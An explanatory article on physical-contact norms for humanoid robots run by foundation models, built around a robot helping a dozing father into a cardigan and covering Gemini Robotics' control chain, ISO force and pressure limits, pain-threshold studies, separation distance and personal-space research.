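# Norms of physical contact for robots controlled by foundation models

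## What a contact norm is and how foundation models move robots

A contact norm is a rule, shared or personal, about who may approach or touch whom, where on the body, for what purpose, how hard and with what permission. People follow these rules all day without writing them down. For example, a nurse may hold a stranger's wrist to count the pulse, but a passenger in the next seat on a bus may not, even with a lighter grip.

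Such rules mattered little while robots worked behind fences, and most robots still do repetitive factory jobs. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, on work like spray-painting cars. Newer robots run on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. In a robot, these models plan actions or produce movements. The robot takes an instruction in ordinary words and carries it out with movements that no engineer worked out beforehand, including any contact with a person's body.

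Few of these robots touch anyone yet. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids (robots of roughly human shape) in the first half of 2026. Over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That leaves at most 3% for everything else, and there is no separate figure for homes. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower total of about 19,100, with over 70% in industrial and commercial use. The two splits are hard to reconcile unless robots rented out for shows count as "commercial" in one and "entertainment" in the other.

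Care is an even smaller business. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024, compared with about 20 million consumer robots of all kinds. The company 1X sells a humanoid for the home, NEO, for $20,000, but an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steers it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still lacks reliable autonomy.

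The following example is slightly beyond what home robots on the market can do. A daughter, on her way out, tells a home humanoid to help her father into his cardigan. He is dozing in an armchair. The robot has to cross the room, come within arm's length, ease him forward off the chair back, guide each forearm into a sleeve, and pull the cardigan over his shoulders. He may wake up while the robot is doing this.

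### Norms, habits, preferences and safety limits

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential account of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group when enough people know of it and prefer to follow it, provided that they hold two beliefs. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, which she calls a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with a penalty for those who don't.

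The armchair example shows how habits, preferences and norms differ. Suppose the father always puts his left arm in first. That is a habit, since he does it regardless of what others do, and nobody minds if he stops. His dislike of wool against his neck is a preference, since he would dislike it just as much if everyone else loved it. But there is a norm against handling a sleeping man's body without good reason, since most people don't do it, expect the same of each other, and would rebuke someone who did.

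A safety limit differs in kind from all three. The force that bruises his forearm depends on skin, blood vessels and bone, and it would stay the same even if everyone in town decided that bruises were fine. He can waive the norm with a nod, and he can also accept the risk of a bruise, but accepting the risk doesn't make his forearm any harder to bruise.

A robot can also stay well inside its safety limits and still break norms. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a hidden operator drove a rubbish barrel on wheels around a university café for five days, and deliberately approached people from behind or in mid-conversation. This was rude, but no force sensor would have registered it, because the barrel moved slowly and touched no one. Of 106 approaches, 42 ended with someone throwing rubbish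 in and 64 with the robot backing off from people who showed no interest. Some of those people presumably had no rubbish, so rudeness can't explain all 64.

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz define a norm with much the same elements as Bicchieri, but in a form that a machine could store. In their work on norm competence, including *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), written with Paul Bello, a norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. Their engineering problem is how a robot should represent norms, activate the right ones in the right place, and learn them.

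This version is easier to apply to robots. Bicchieri's conditions concern the preferences and beliefs of whoever follows the rule, and it is far from clear that a robot has either in her sense. The robot doesn't need them here, because the expectations can belong to the people in the room and the robot's job is to meet those expectations.

Malle and Scheutz count a rule as a norm only if enough members of the community already follow it. On Bicchieri's account, a norm can exist while nobody follows it, but people's willingness to follow it still depends on believing that enough others do. Care robots are selling only in the hundreds, and hardly anyone has seen a robot dress a person well or badly, so there is little existing practice and little basis for such a belief. People will presumably borrow from what they expect of nurses, daughters or washing machines, and they may not all use the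 same comparison. Bu and colleagues quote a related objection by Brinck and co-authors to attempts to determine the proper distance for a robot by laboratory measurement. Brinck and co-authors argue that norms emerge from behaviour and depend on social expectations, "not the opposite."

A rule that only one person holds, such as "Leave my left shoulder alone," can be a contact norm even though it is not a custom anywhere. It counts because people share a broader norm that each person may set terms for their own body, and others demand that those terms be kept. The father's dislike of wool at his neck is only a preference until he tells the household, when it becomes one of his terms.

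### Seven fields

A contact norm precise enough to build into a robot has seven fields.

| Field | What it settles | Entry for the cardigan |
|---|---|---|
| Who touches | Which person or machine makes the contact, and who steers it | The humanoid, run by its own models; a remote operator would need a separate entry |
| Who is touched | Whose body | The father, not a visitor asleep in the same chair |
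| Body region | Where contact may fall | Hands, arms, shoulders, upper back |
| Purpose | What the contact is for | Getting the cardigan on |
| Force and duration | How hard and how long | A light guiding force, well below what causes pain there, until the sleeve is on |
| Distance and approach | How near, how fast, from which side | Slowly, from the front, where he can see it |
| Permission | Who has agreed, to what, and whether the agreement still stands | His own yes, given awake, which he can take back mid-sleeve |

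The daughter's instruction specifies two of these, the father and the cardigan, and perhaps part of a third, since she addressed the robot. The robot or its makers must supply the rest.

The fields also depend on each other. "Never grip his arm hard" sounds sensible, but because it specifies a region and a force without a purpose, it also forbids a hard grip that could stop him from falling out of his chair. Whoever wrote a rule with an empty field usually had only one situation in mind.

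### From the instruction to the motors

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Gemini Robotics 2, a family of three models that Google DeepMind released on July 30, 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is an embodied-reasoning model that plans the steps of a task and calls on other software to carry them out. The model also called Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements and can control a whole humanoid. On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself.

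The daughter's words go to ER 2, which takes in text, sound and images but outputs only text. Some of that text is requests to run functions. A developer declares each thing the robot can do as one of these functions ("tools"), with a name, a description and a list of parameters. Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*, tells developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", so that the model waits for the robot to report back before selecting another step. The streaming version receives at most one camera frame per second. A frame alone does not trigger reasoning, so the developer's program has to send a text or audio prompt with it, which Google's sample code does about once a second.

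ER 2 then passes the movement to a VLA (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). In the cardigan case, the VLA might receive an instruction such as "slide the left sleeve over his hand". The on-device model combines an instruction like this with camera images and readings of the robot's joints, and outputs a series of numbers, according to its fact sheet, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

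In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini Robotics On-Device on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The numbers were target angles for the arm and hand joints, plus a walking velocity and a heading for the lower body. Each block of commands covered 1.6 seconds, and the model planned the next block only after the robot had carried out the previous one.

The final piece of software is the low-level controller, which turns commanded movements into motor torques. Google DeepMind leaves collision-free motion, balance and force control to this controller, and also recommends separate safety mechanisms in the hardware.

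Google has published no control rate for Gemini Robotics 2, according to the blog post *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* (2026). In *Helix*, from another robot maker, Figure, the planning model runs at 7 to 9 cycles a second and the action model at 200. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes an additional controller for balance and contact that runs at 1,000 cycles a second. If a robot combined Figure's two faster layers with ER 2's one frame a second, it would issue 200 sets of joint targets and 1,000 motor commands between one picture and the next. In that time, a hand moving at a slow 25 centimetres a second could get from the father's collar to his face.

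This system probably couldn't dress him well today. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* gives success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb but 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag, and a cardigan on a man is much floppier than either bag. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also gives terms of use that rule out safety-critical work, such as healthcare, and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

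### Which link can set which field

Purpose, permission and the identity of the person touched should be handled at the top of the chain, because only the embodied-reasoning model has the daughter's words and a view of the room and can also hold a conversation. It speaks by calling a text-to-speech tool, just as it calls tools for other actions. A developer could also write the dressing function so that it runs only after the program has recorded a yes from the father. The lower levels receive nothing about purpose, permission or identity, and the same list of joint angles could move the hand to straighten a sleeve or stroke an arm.

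People mostly decide who touches before the chain starts, when they choose whether the models or a remote operator will control the robot. Several links in the chain determine the body region and the approach. The planner can specify a region or an approach from the front, but the VLA produces the path, and the controller can keep the hand out of a forbidden zone only if another component keeps sending it the position of the father's body.

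Force belongs at the bottom, and a rule in words does not reach it. Many controllers make a joint behave like a spring: the further the arm is from its commanded position, the harder the motors push. If the commanded position lies a distance d beneath the surface of the father's forearm, and the forearm doesn't give, the hand presses with a force of roughly

F = k × d

where k is the stiffness of the spring. Say the cameras misjudge the arm under the wool and the target ends up 2 centimetres too deep. With a soft setting of 200 newtons per metre, the hand presses with 4 newtons, about the weight of a 400-gram tin. With a stiff setting of 2,000, it presses with 40. The instruction was the same both times, and so were the joint targets. Chen and colleagues make the general point about their humanoid: one and the same block of commands can have different physical results, depending on delay,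 on how closely the controller tracks its targets, on how far the robot yields and on what it touches. Their robot was handling boxes, cups and plates. A man who shifts in his chair can only add to the variation.

The word "gently" may still help. A VLA trained on demonstrations with that label could well move more slowly or aim less deep, which would lower the force on most occasions but not cap it. To cap the force, a controller that can measure or estimate it has to receive a limit in newtons. A developer could add a maximum force to the parameters of the dressing function, but it has no effect unless the function's code passes it to that controller. The robot also has to sense the contact. Figure's fingertip sensors register a load of three grams, but they can't detect the robot's elbow leaning on his chest.

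Duration falls in between. The planner can decide that a sleeve is on and end the step. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, on Google's test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video. An error of nearly a second is fine when the robot is moving on to the second sleeve, but a second is a long time to leave a person's thumb bent back in a cuff.

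### Four questions about one cardigan

The daughter's request raises four questions: will the robot hurt him, is it too close, is this touch appropriate, and has he agreed to it? People can easily merge these into "is it safe?" and mistake a good answer to one for a good answer to the rest.

Suppose the robot steadies itself with a soft palm on his thigh. This doesn't hurt him, but the thigh is still the wrong place to put a hand. Or suppose he is awake and has agreed to be touched, and the robot touches only his arm, and only to dress him. He has a bad shoulder, though, and a pull that would slide a sleeve onto most people wrenches it. The touch hurts him even though it is appropriate and he agreed to it.

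Distance is also a separate question from the others. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. (Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* called an earlier version of this feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".) That is a good rule for tidying a room. In the armchair case, the robot's task is to dress the person, so the area is never clear and a robot that followed the rule would stay halted indefinitely. Lifting the rule for dressing still doesn't settle how close the robot may come. The man may be glad of the cardigan and still hate having a machine lean over him from behind, because he agreed only to be dressed.

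Agreement is the hardest part of this case. If the daughter tucked the cardigan round him herself while he slept, few people would object. She has asked the robot to do it instead, which changes the entry under "who touches", and it isn't obvious that she can pass her standing with her father on to the robot. The robot could wake him and ask, but waking him is itself an approach, and a man who opens his eyes to find a humanoid bending over him may say yes mainly to make it back away.

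## Contact that hurts: force and pressure limits

Of the four questions about the cardigan, the one about pain and injury has the most numbers behind it. Machinery standards define harm as physical injury or damage to health. An injury is damage to tissue, anything from a bruise to a broken bone. Pain usually starts earlier. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as the point where a growing feeling of pressure turns into a first feeling of pain. The threshold differs between people, and in the same person from one time to another. (DGUV is the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers, which have paid for much of the research on robots and pain.)

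A limit set at the onset of pain leaves a margin before injury. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that starting an injury takes about three times as much force as causing slight pain in the skin. The German insurers' earlier recommendations, quoted in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), were laxer and ruled out bleeding wounds, fractures and lasting damage to the skeleton, but not bruises.

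### Bumps, traps and small surfaces

A push that does no harm to an arm that is free to move can hurt one that is pinned against a surface. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) therefore separates two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, the body part can recoil or pull back from the robot. In a quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp the body part against something else. A robot hand that bumps the father's forearm will push it aside if it hangs over the side of the chair. If the forearm lies on the armrest, the hand traps it there, and the force lasts as long as the motors keep pushing.

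People can take more force in a bump than in a clamp, according to earlier experiments that Behrens and Pliske (2019) review in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report from the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg. They also explain why a designer needs a limit on pressure as well as on force. Pressure is force divided by area, so a small hard surface can hurt at a force that a padded palm could apply without trouble. For a contact area A, the highest permitted force is

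F(A) = p × A, up to a ceiling of F_max

where p is the pressure limit and F_max the force limit for that part of the body. Take a forearm with a pressure limit of 180 newtons per square centimetre and a force limit of 160 newtons. The two limits meet at an area of about 0.9 square centimetres, roughly a small fingernail. Below that size, pressure decides. A metal edge that touches the arm over 0.2 square centimetres reaches the limit at 36 newtons.

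Pain may not follow this curve very well. Lucas and colleagues pressed three square plungers, 7, 14 and 24 millimetres wide, into the arms of 11 men. The middle plunger needed the most force to cause pain at every point they tested, but if the curve were right, the widest should have needed at least as much as the others. Just above the elbow, the average force at pain onset was 20 newtons for the small plunger, 64 for the middle one and 32 for the large one. The researchers have no settled explanation, and their sample was small.

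### The ISO table

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods for keeping workers safe is to maintain a protective separation distance, which leaves the robot enough room to stop before it reaches someone. Another, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps force and pressure below limits set for each region of the body.

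The table of limits rests on uneven evidence. KAN (2014), a German commission on safety standards, describes a search of 1,036 research papers that found only 37 relevant to judging the mechanical risks of such robots. The clamping pressures came from experiments in Mainz by Muttray and colleagues. The force values came from a literature survey, and nobody had checked them on volunteers, according to *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021). ISO set the limits for impacts by multiplying the clamping values by a scaling factor, which is two for the chest, forearm and hand. It permitted no impacts to the head and neck, according to slides from Fraunhofer IFF.

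Behrens and Zimmermann list replacement force limits for bumps, based on Fraunhofer's own volunteers. The table sets them beside the 2016 values.

| Body region | Clamping pressure, ISO/TS 15066 (N/cm²) | Clamping force, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Bump force, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Bump force, Behrens and Zimmermann (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 110 | 65 | No impact permitted | 70 |
| Chest (breastbone) | 120 | 140 | 280 | 110 |
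| Forearm (muscle) | 180 | 160 | 320 | 170 |
| Hand (palm) | 260 | 140 | 280 | 360 |

The chest figures are worrying because the older limit is two and a half times what the Fraunhofer volunteers' data support. For the palm, the older limit is stricter than necessary. The comparison is not exact, because straps and cushions held the volunteers' bodies in place, whereas someone bumped by a passing robot can move with the impact.

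In February 2025 ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into a full standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), usually called ISO 10218-2:2025. The contact limits are now in its Annex M, and anyone designing a robot installation today should use those figures instead of the 2016 table. ISO labels this annex "informative", which means it is guidance, while the annex on separation distances is "normative", which means it is part of the requirements.

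ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot arm depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. A companion standard, ISO 10218-1:2025, covers the robot before anyone has fitted it with a tool or given it a task. On September 7, 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Manufacturers who follow them can now presume that their machines meet the safety requirements of EU machinery law that the standards cover.

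### What the volunteers did, and who they were

Muttray and colleagues tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. An automatic device called an algometer pushed a square plunger with rounded edges, about 1.9 square centimetres in area, straight into the skin. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons a second. The volunteer pressed a hand-held switch when the pressure became just noticeably painful, and the plunger drew back. They tested each point three times.

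Thresholds varied widely from person to person. The median was 15 newtons at the jaw muscle, and the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 9 to 26. The median was 58 newtons at the tip of the index finger, with a range from 35 to 102. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than women and people in other jobs.

Because pain thresholds vary so widely, setting a limit means choosing where in the range to put it. Behrens and Zimmermann set their force limits at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' thresholds, and ISO's clamping pressure limits are at the same percentile of the Mainz data. A "pain-onset limit" is therefore a level by which three quarters of the people tested had felt at least slight pain.

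The choice has practical effects. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a class of weak robots that face lighter requirements for their safety controls under ISO 10218-1:2025. These "Class I" robots have at most 10 kilograms of moving mass, move at no more than 250 millimetres a second and press with no more than 50 newtons. According to the paper, 50 newtons is below the pain-onset limits for every area in the Mainz study. It is also below the lowest force limit in the 2016 table, 65 newtons for the face. But nine in ten Mainz volunteers had reported pain at the jaw by 26 newtons. The robot hand that pressed with 40 newtons in the cardigan example would stay well within the forearm limit, but the same force on the father's jaw would probably hurt.

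Fraunhofer researchers tested bumps as well as clamping. Behrens and Pliske report on three studies from 2015 to 2019, with groups of 10 to 40 people of working age. The researchers used a hand-cranked algometer for clamping and a pendulum for bumps. The pendulum usually weighed about 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms and could strike at up to 1.25 metres a second. They released it from a little higher each time until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before the blow. The researchers used a hard square plunger to find pressure limits and a soft foam disc to find force limits. They started with the arms and legs, and moved on to the head and trunk only after finding that pain set in well below the force that could cause a severe injury.

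Other volunteer studies have come from South Korea. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 men at 15 points. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, tested 40 healthy men at 29 points and measured both when pain began and the most they could bear. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations* (2024) covers impacts on 37 people. Its 75th-percentile values differed considerably from those of earlier studies, which the researchers attributed to different contact conditions. They want a method for merging the results before anyone calls a limit definitive.

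None of these groups closely resembles the people a care robot would touch. The Mainz volunteers were 18 to 66 years old, with a median age of 31.5. Muttray and colleagues excluded anyone who was pregnant, took blood thinners or painkillers, or had weakened bones, a skin disease, chronic pain or a nerve disorder. They also excluded people who could not understand and consent to the study, which would exclude many people with dementia. These precautions were sensible because the experiment deliberately caused pain. The researchers warn that their results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

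The effect of age is harder to judge. Muttray and colleagues found that it made little difference, whereas Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people had lower pain thresholds. Both can be true if thresholds fall mostly after age 66, because the Mainz data would not show that change.

### From a force to a speed

A force limit is hard to use when programming a robot to move through a room, because the force exists only once the robot has hit someone. The designer needs a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 contains a short calculation for deriving one from the force limit for a bump.

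Suppose a robot part with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body region with effective mass m_H. Effective mass is the share of the total mass that is involved in the collision. For a forearm that can swing away, it is much less than the mass of the whole person. In the specification, m_R is estimated as the mass of the robot's payload plus half the mass of its moving parts.

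At the moment when the robot has pressed deepest into the body, the two move together at one speed. The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is ½μv², where μ, the reduced mass, follows from

1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

That energy has gone into squeezing the tissue. If the tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness k, then pressing it until it pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

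F²/2k = ½μv², so v = F/√(μk)

With F as the force limit in newtons, k in newtons per metre and the masses in kilograms, v is the highest permitted speed of approach in metres per second. (Here k is the stiffness of the body. In the cardigan example it was the stiffness of the robot's controller.)

For the chest, the 2016 force limit for a bump is 280 newtons, and the effective mass is 40 kilograms. InMotion's vendor guide *Cobot Safety* confirms that the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 per metre. For a robot with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, μ is 4.44 kilograms and the permitted speed v is 280/√(4.44 × 25,000), or about 0.84 metres a second, which is a slow walk. If a humanoid with an effective mass of 30 kilograms stumbles into someone, the permitted speed falls to 0.43 metres a second.

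The calculated speed depends on the force limit used. With the breastbone values from Behrens and Zimmermann, 110 newtons and 25.6 newtons per millimetre, the 5-kilogram robot may approach at only 0.33 metres a second. The stiffness barely changed, so nearly all of the difference comes from replacing a force limit from the literature with one from volunteer studies. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) treats limits from the German volunteer studies as ready for use in hazard assessment, so two careful engineers could arrive at quite different speeds for the same robot.

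For a forearm that is free to move, the 2016 values are a force limit of 320 newtons, a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 2 kilograms, which allow the same robot to approach at about 1.34 metres a second. The Fraunhofer values of 170 newtons and 20.9 newtons per millimetre lower this to 0.98. Real tissue is soft at first and then stiffens, but the single-spring model leaves out the soft start. Behrens and Zimmermann measured only 6.4 newtons per millimetre over the first 6.6 millimetres of forearm muscle. Including this softer range raises the permitted speed to about 1.05, so the single-spring limit is slightly conservative.

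If the forearm is back on the armrest, it can't swing away, so its effective mass is in practice unlimited and μ rises to the robot's full 5 kilograms. If a cautious designer also applies the 2016 clamping limit of 160 newtons, the permitted speed drops from 1.34 to 0.36 metres a second. Even that speed is too high if the motors keep pushing, because the formula treats the robot as a coasting mass. The robot's program would need to detect whether the father's arm is resting on something, which a sleeve or a blanket could easily hide from its cameras.

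### "Below the pain limit, therefore acceptable"

To conclude that a robot's touch is acceptable because it stays under these limits, we have to assume four things: that the limits cover the contact in question, that the person being touched will feel no pain below them, that contact which doesn't hurt doesn't injure, and that contact which neither hurts nor injures is acceptable.

The limits apply only to blunt or fairly blunt surfaces that press or strike. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a weak, force-limited robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. A force limit alone doesn't make it acceptable, because a blade can cut at a force that would be painless from a blunt plunger. The limits don't cover pulling either. A robot that tugs the father's sleeve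 could wrench his bad shoulder without its fingers ever pressing hard on his skin.

Some parts of the body were too dangerous to test. Muttray and colleagues avoided the eyes and the larynx. Behrens and Pliske ruled out all tests on the neck muscle, because nerves that control vital functions run close by and a load might make a volunteer black out and fall. The worst harm from a load on the neck may therefore come without pain as a warning, which matters even for a robot helping someone into a cardigan, since the collar can press on the neck.

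Because the limit is set at the 75th percentile, some people will feel pain below it. A particular person might not, but only a measurement on that person could show this.

For healthy adults, it is fairly safe to assume that contact that causes no pain causes no injury. In the Mainz study, 12,047 measurements left 211 visible changes to the skin, mostly redness that faded within minutes. But 10 people also got a total of 16 small bruises, at forces they had identified as only just painful. All the bruises appeared in the second round of measurements or later, so repetition may matter. A robot that helps someone dress every morning will repeat contact far more often than the study did.

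ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft report on contact with machines in general, sorts contacts by how often they happen. It also has a separate group for sliding contact, where a surface presses on the skin and drags along it, as a sleeve does. The Mainz and Fraunhofer plungers pushed straight in, so their results provide little evidence of how dragging affects thin, fragile skin.

Pain is also a poor warning for people who have lost some feeling. Lucas and colleagues repeated their tests after numbing the skin with an anaesthetic cream. With the largest plunger, the average force at pain onset just above the elbow rose from 32 to 77 newtons, although the cream did not make the arm any harder to injure. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes could have similarly reduced feeling all the time, but the Mainz screening excluded people with diabetes or disturbed sensation.

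The last premise would fail even if all of that were settled, because a painless touch can still be unwelcome, as the soft palm on the father's thigh was.

### Limits for adult workers

ISO can fairly answer most of these objections by saying that it never offered the limits for such uses. ISO 10218-2:2025 covers "working adults" in places where the public has no access or only restricted access. It excludes medical uses, healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, consumer products and the lifting of people. The 2016 specification had already excluded non-industrial robots, although ISO added that its safety principles could be useful elsewhere. Service robots and humanoids have separate standards. If a robot bruises a fragile 85-year-old at a "safe" force, the injury is evidence against applying the limit outside its intended scope, but not against ISO's use of it in a factory.

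In The Robot Report, Demaitre quotes a researcher who hoped that pain-onset limits might eventually help bring robot arms into homes for domestic work.

Fragility is only one problem with applying factory limits in the home. Muttray and colleagues stress that clamping a factory worker is an unwanted event, and that designers must make contact as unlikely as they can. The limits are there for when contact happens anyway. A dressing robot has to hold a person's arm to do its job, and it touches the person deliberately many times in a few minutes. A force that a worker can tolerate once a year, by accident, would be miserable to feel repeatedly while getting dressed.

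A designer could start by choosing a lower percentile. At the fingertip, going from the Mainz median to the 10th percentile lowers the force from 58 to 35 newtons, at which about nine in ten of those volunteers had not yet reported pain. Because permitted speed is proportional to force, the robot would also have to slow down by 40%. The new limit would still be a pain limit, based on volunteers with a median age of 31.5. Some researchers scale pain data down further to estimate what is comfortable, but starting with a very light touch and asking the father how it feels is more direct.

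## How close is too close: protective distance and personal space

Force and pressure limits apply once the robot has reached the father. While it is still crossing the room, distance matters. People easily confuse the protective separation distance, which gives the robot room to stop, with personal space, the distance within which another's approach causes discomfort, whether or not there is danger.

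A small robot with good brakes could reliably stop ten centimetres from the father's nose, but he would hate having it that close. If he were asleep, a heavy robot could get too close to stop in time without causing him any discomfort before it hit him.

### The gap a robot needs to stop

Engineers can calculate the protective separation distance. In ISO's method of speed and separation monitoring, a robot keeps measuring the gap between its moving parts and the nearest person. It slows down or stops before that gap becomes smaller than

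S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The term v_h(T_r + T_s) is the distance the person walks, at speed v_h, during the robot's reaction time T_r and braking time T_s. The robot travels v_r T_r before it starts to brake and a further S_s, its stopping distance, while braking. C is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives a default v_h of 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

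*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the protective distance for a robot whose hand can move at 5 metres a second. The robot takes 4 milliseconds to react and another 100 to brake, and its hand travels 2 centimetres before braking and 5 during it. A walking person covers 16.6 centimetres in that time, so the total is 23.6 centimetres, without any allowance for C or for error in the person's position. The braking figures look optimistic. A hand that slows evenly from 5 metres a second to zero in 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 44 centimetres.

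A slower robot can need a larger gap than a faster one. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a distance of about 80 centimetres for a UR3, a small arm, moving at half a metre a second. The arm's own movement adds little at that speed, so most of the distance must come from the person's walking and the allowances for the sensors. The researchers also measured from the base of the arm, although the hand can reach half a metre beyond it. Slow sensing generally increases the distance needed. If a robot relied on a model that receives one camera frame a second to notice people, someone could walk 1.6 metres between frames.

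Solving the sum for the robot's speed gives a speed limit that changes with the gap, which is how *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats it. If the robot brakes at a steady rate a, and C covers all the sensing errors, then at a gap S its highest permitted speed towards the person is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

Suppose a home robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and needs a sensing allowance of 10 centimetres. When a walking person is 1.5 metres away, the robot may move at up to 1.25 metres per second. At 50 centimetres, its limit is 0.3 metres per second, and at 26 centimetres it has to stand still.

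A robot can't dress a man from 26 centimetres away. If it tracks him and detects that he isn't moving, it can set v_h, his assumed speed, to zero and move slowly to 10 centimetres away, though he may wake up and lift an arm. To get any closer, it has to switch to power and force limiting.

### Hall's four zones

Personal space has no formula like the one for protective distance. The usual starting point is *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) by the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who described four zones around a person. The intimate zone extends to about 45 centimetres and is for embracing or whispering. In the personal zone, up to 120 centimetres, two people can still touch fingers if both stretch out their arms. Most conversations with colleagues and strangers take place in the social zone, which ends at about 360 centimetres. The public zone beyond it is for speeches.

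Hall based his distance figures on observations and interviews, mostly with middle-class adults from the northeastern United States, and he warned that they did not represent even Americans in general. Distances also differ between countries. Robot engineers nevertheless often treat his figures as constants. Hall was also describing where people stand when they deal with one another, which is only indirect evidence of where discomfort begins.

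When Bu and colleagues sent a robotic rubbish barrel among the customers in a café, people most often glanced up at it from about 1.2 metres away, which is Hall's boundary between the personal and social zones. The match is interesting, but a glance shows only that someone has noticed the robot.

### How close people let robots come

In 2005, Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues tested whether Hall's zones carry over to robots (*The Influence of Subjects' Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones*). In a room furnished like a living room, 28 university staff and students walked towards a PeopleBot, a mechanical-looking robot 1.1 metres tall, and stopped where they felt comfortable. Sixty per cent stopped in the personal or social zone. The other 40% came closer than 45 centimetres, a distance people normally reserve for lovers and close friends. The robot then drove towards each person at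 about a metre a second until they said "Stop", and 38% let it come to 50 centimetres, the closest its safety system allowed.

Walters and colleagues suspect that the people who came so close did not see the robot as a social being. Their procedure may have contributed, because between the comfort measurements they asked people to stand as close to the robot as they physically could, which may have made an ordinary distance feel generous afterwards. They also read the distances off video to the nearest 25 centimetres, so a person near the 45-centimetre line could have been recorded on either side of it.

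Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, had 30 people walk up to a robot and then stand still while it approached them, sometimes under its own control and sometimes under an operator's. Mead and Matarić, reviewing this study in *Robots Have Needs Too*, report average comfortable distances of 25 to 52 centimetres. When they tested the same type of robot, a PR2, they got an average of 94 centimetres, but they had asked about conversation, and people stand further away to talk than the closest distance they find comfortable. Averages in other studies go up to 180 centimetres, and part of the spread across studies comes from the wording of the question.

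Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Data for: How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, describe the data behind their meta-analysis, which statistically pools experiments on this question. When published papers lacked information, they emailed researchers for it or estimated it from graphs. A pooled average can't be more precise than those estimates, and it is hard to interpret if it mixes the distances people keep when talking with the closest distances they will tolerate.

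### Which influences held up

Familiarity has the most consistent effect on distance. In Takayama and Pantofaru's experiment, people with experience of robots or pets stood closer to the robot. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues found in *Personal Space in Human-Robot Interaction at Work* (2022) that distances shrank as their 72 participants got used to a factory robot. A distance that suits the father on the first day may be needlessly large a month later.

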